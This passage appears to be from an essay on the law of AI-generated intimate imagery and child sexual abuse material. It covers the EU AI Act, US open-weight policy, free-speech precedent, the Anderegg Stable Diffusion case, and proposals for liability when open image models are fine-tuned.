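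A European ban on AI-generated intimate imagery and CSAM applies from 2 December 2026. The AI Act's prohibitions cover open-source systems too, so a company could not escape them just by publishing its weights. But the act distinguishes a complete AI system from the model inside it. An undressing website is clearly a system, while a weights file without an interface is harder to classify.

The United States has not adopted the controls on image models that Eshoo asked the government to consider in 2022. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict open weights for now but to monitor their risks. Its advice mainly concerned models with at least tens of billions of weights, far more than Stable Diffusion has. The Trump administration went further in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which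 called on the government to encourage open-weight models. This policy does not protect anyone who uses a model to commit a crime.

### Free expression and open research

American free-speech law limits how legislators can restrict generated images. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court held that purely synthetic images of child abuse are protected speech unless they are obscene or depict an actual, identifiable child. Congress responded in 2003 with a law against obscene depictions. Whether an image is obscene depends partly on community standards and on whether the work has serious artistic or other value, so software cannot determine obscenity from the image alone.

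In a recent case that tests these rules on an image generator, prosecutors allege that Steven Anderegg used Stable Diffusion to produce realistic sexual images of children. The trial court dismissed only the charge of possessing the images, relying on a 1969 Supreme Court ruling that people may keep obscene material at home (Lee, 2026, *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*). On 25 August 2026, a federal appeals court agreed that the constitution protects private possession of such images at home if they depict no real person (Gullon-Scott, 2026, *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*). Judge Lee, who wrote the opinion, seemed uneasy with the result and invited the Supreme Court to reconsider its earlier decisions.

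The ruling is narrow, since it leaves in place the charges of producing and distributing the images and of sending such material to a child under 16. But it matters for open weights, which let people make such images in private, and it may help people who challenge laws against possessing a generator. If someone may keep a synthetic image at home, a state will find it harder to justify banning possession of the model that made it. The state would have a good argument if the model had learned from images of real children or depicted a known victim, because the court did not protect images of real people.

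Gullon-Scott argues that a similar ruling could not survive in Britain, which has no real counterpart to the American constitutional rules. When the British government proposed the intimate-image offence, its human-rights analysis concentrated on fair trials and property, and did not discuss the effect on artists or on developers who publish general models. Those developers are probably safe under the reasonable-person test, but a small team without a lawyer may withhold a useful model or remove all nudity from it rather than take the risk.

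Laws on sharing also limit lawful expression. A platform with 48 hours to decide about a disputed picture will often remove it because that is safer, even if the picture is lawful satire or news. This justifies better checks on removal requests, but victims should still have a quick remedy.

Researchers worry that laws meant for abusers will also make it risky to study or modify open models. One proposal that Mai and colleagues cite would make liability for a fine-tuned model depend on whether the fine-tuning introduced a harmful capability that the base model lacked. Someone who made a model better at drawing buildings would then not be responsible for abuse that was already possible with the original, but someone who trained it on images of a victim would be liable. The proposal works less well for components that are harmless on their own. An adapter that reproduces a person's face, for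 example, may add nothing harmful until a user combines it with a model that generates sexual images. It would then be fairer to hold the user responsible, and the adapter's maker only if there is evidence that they made it for that purpose.
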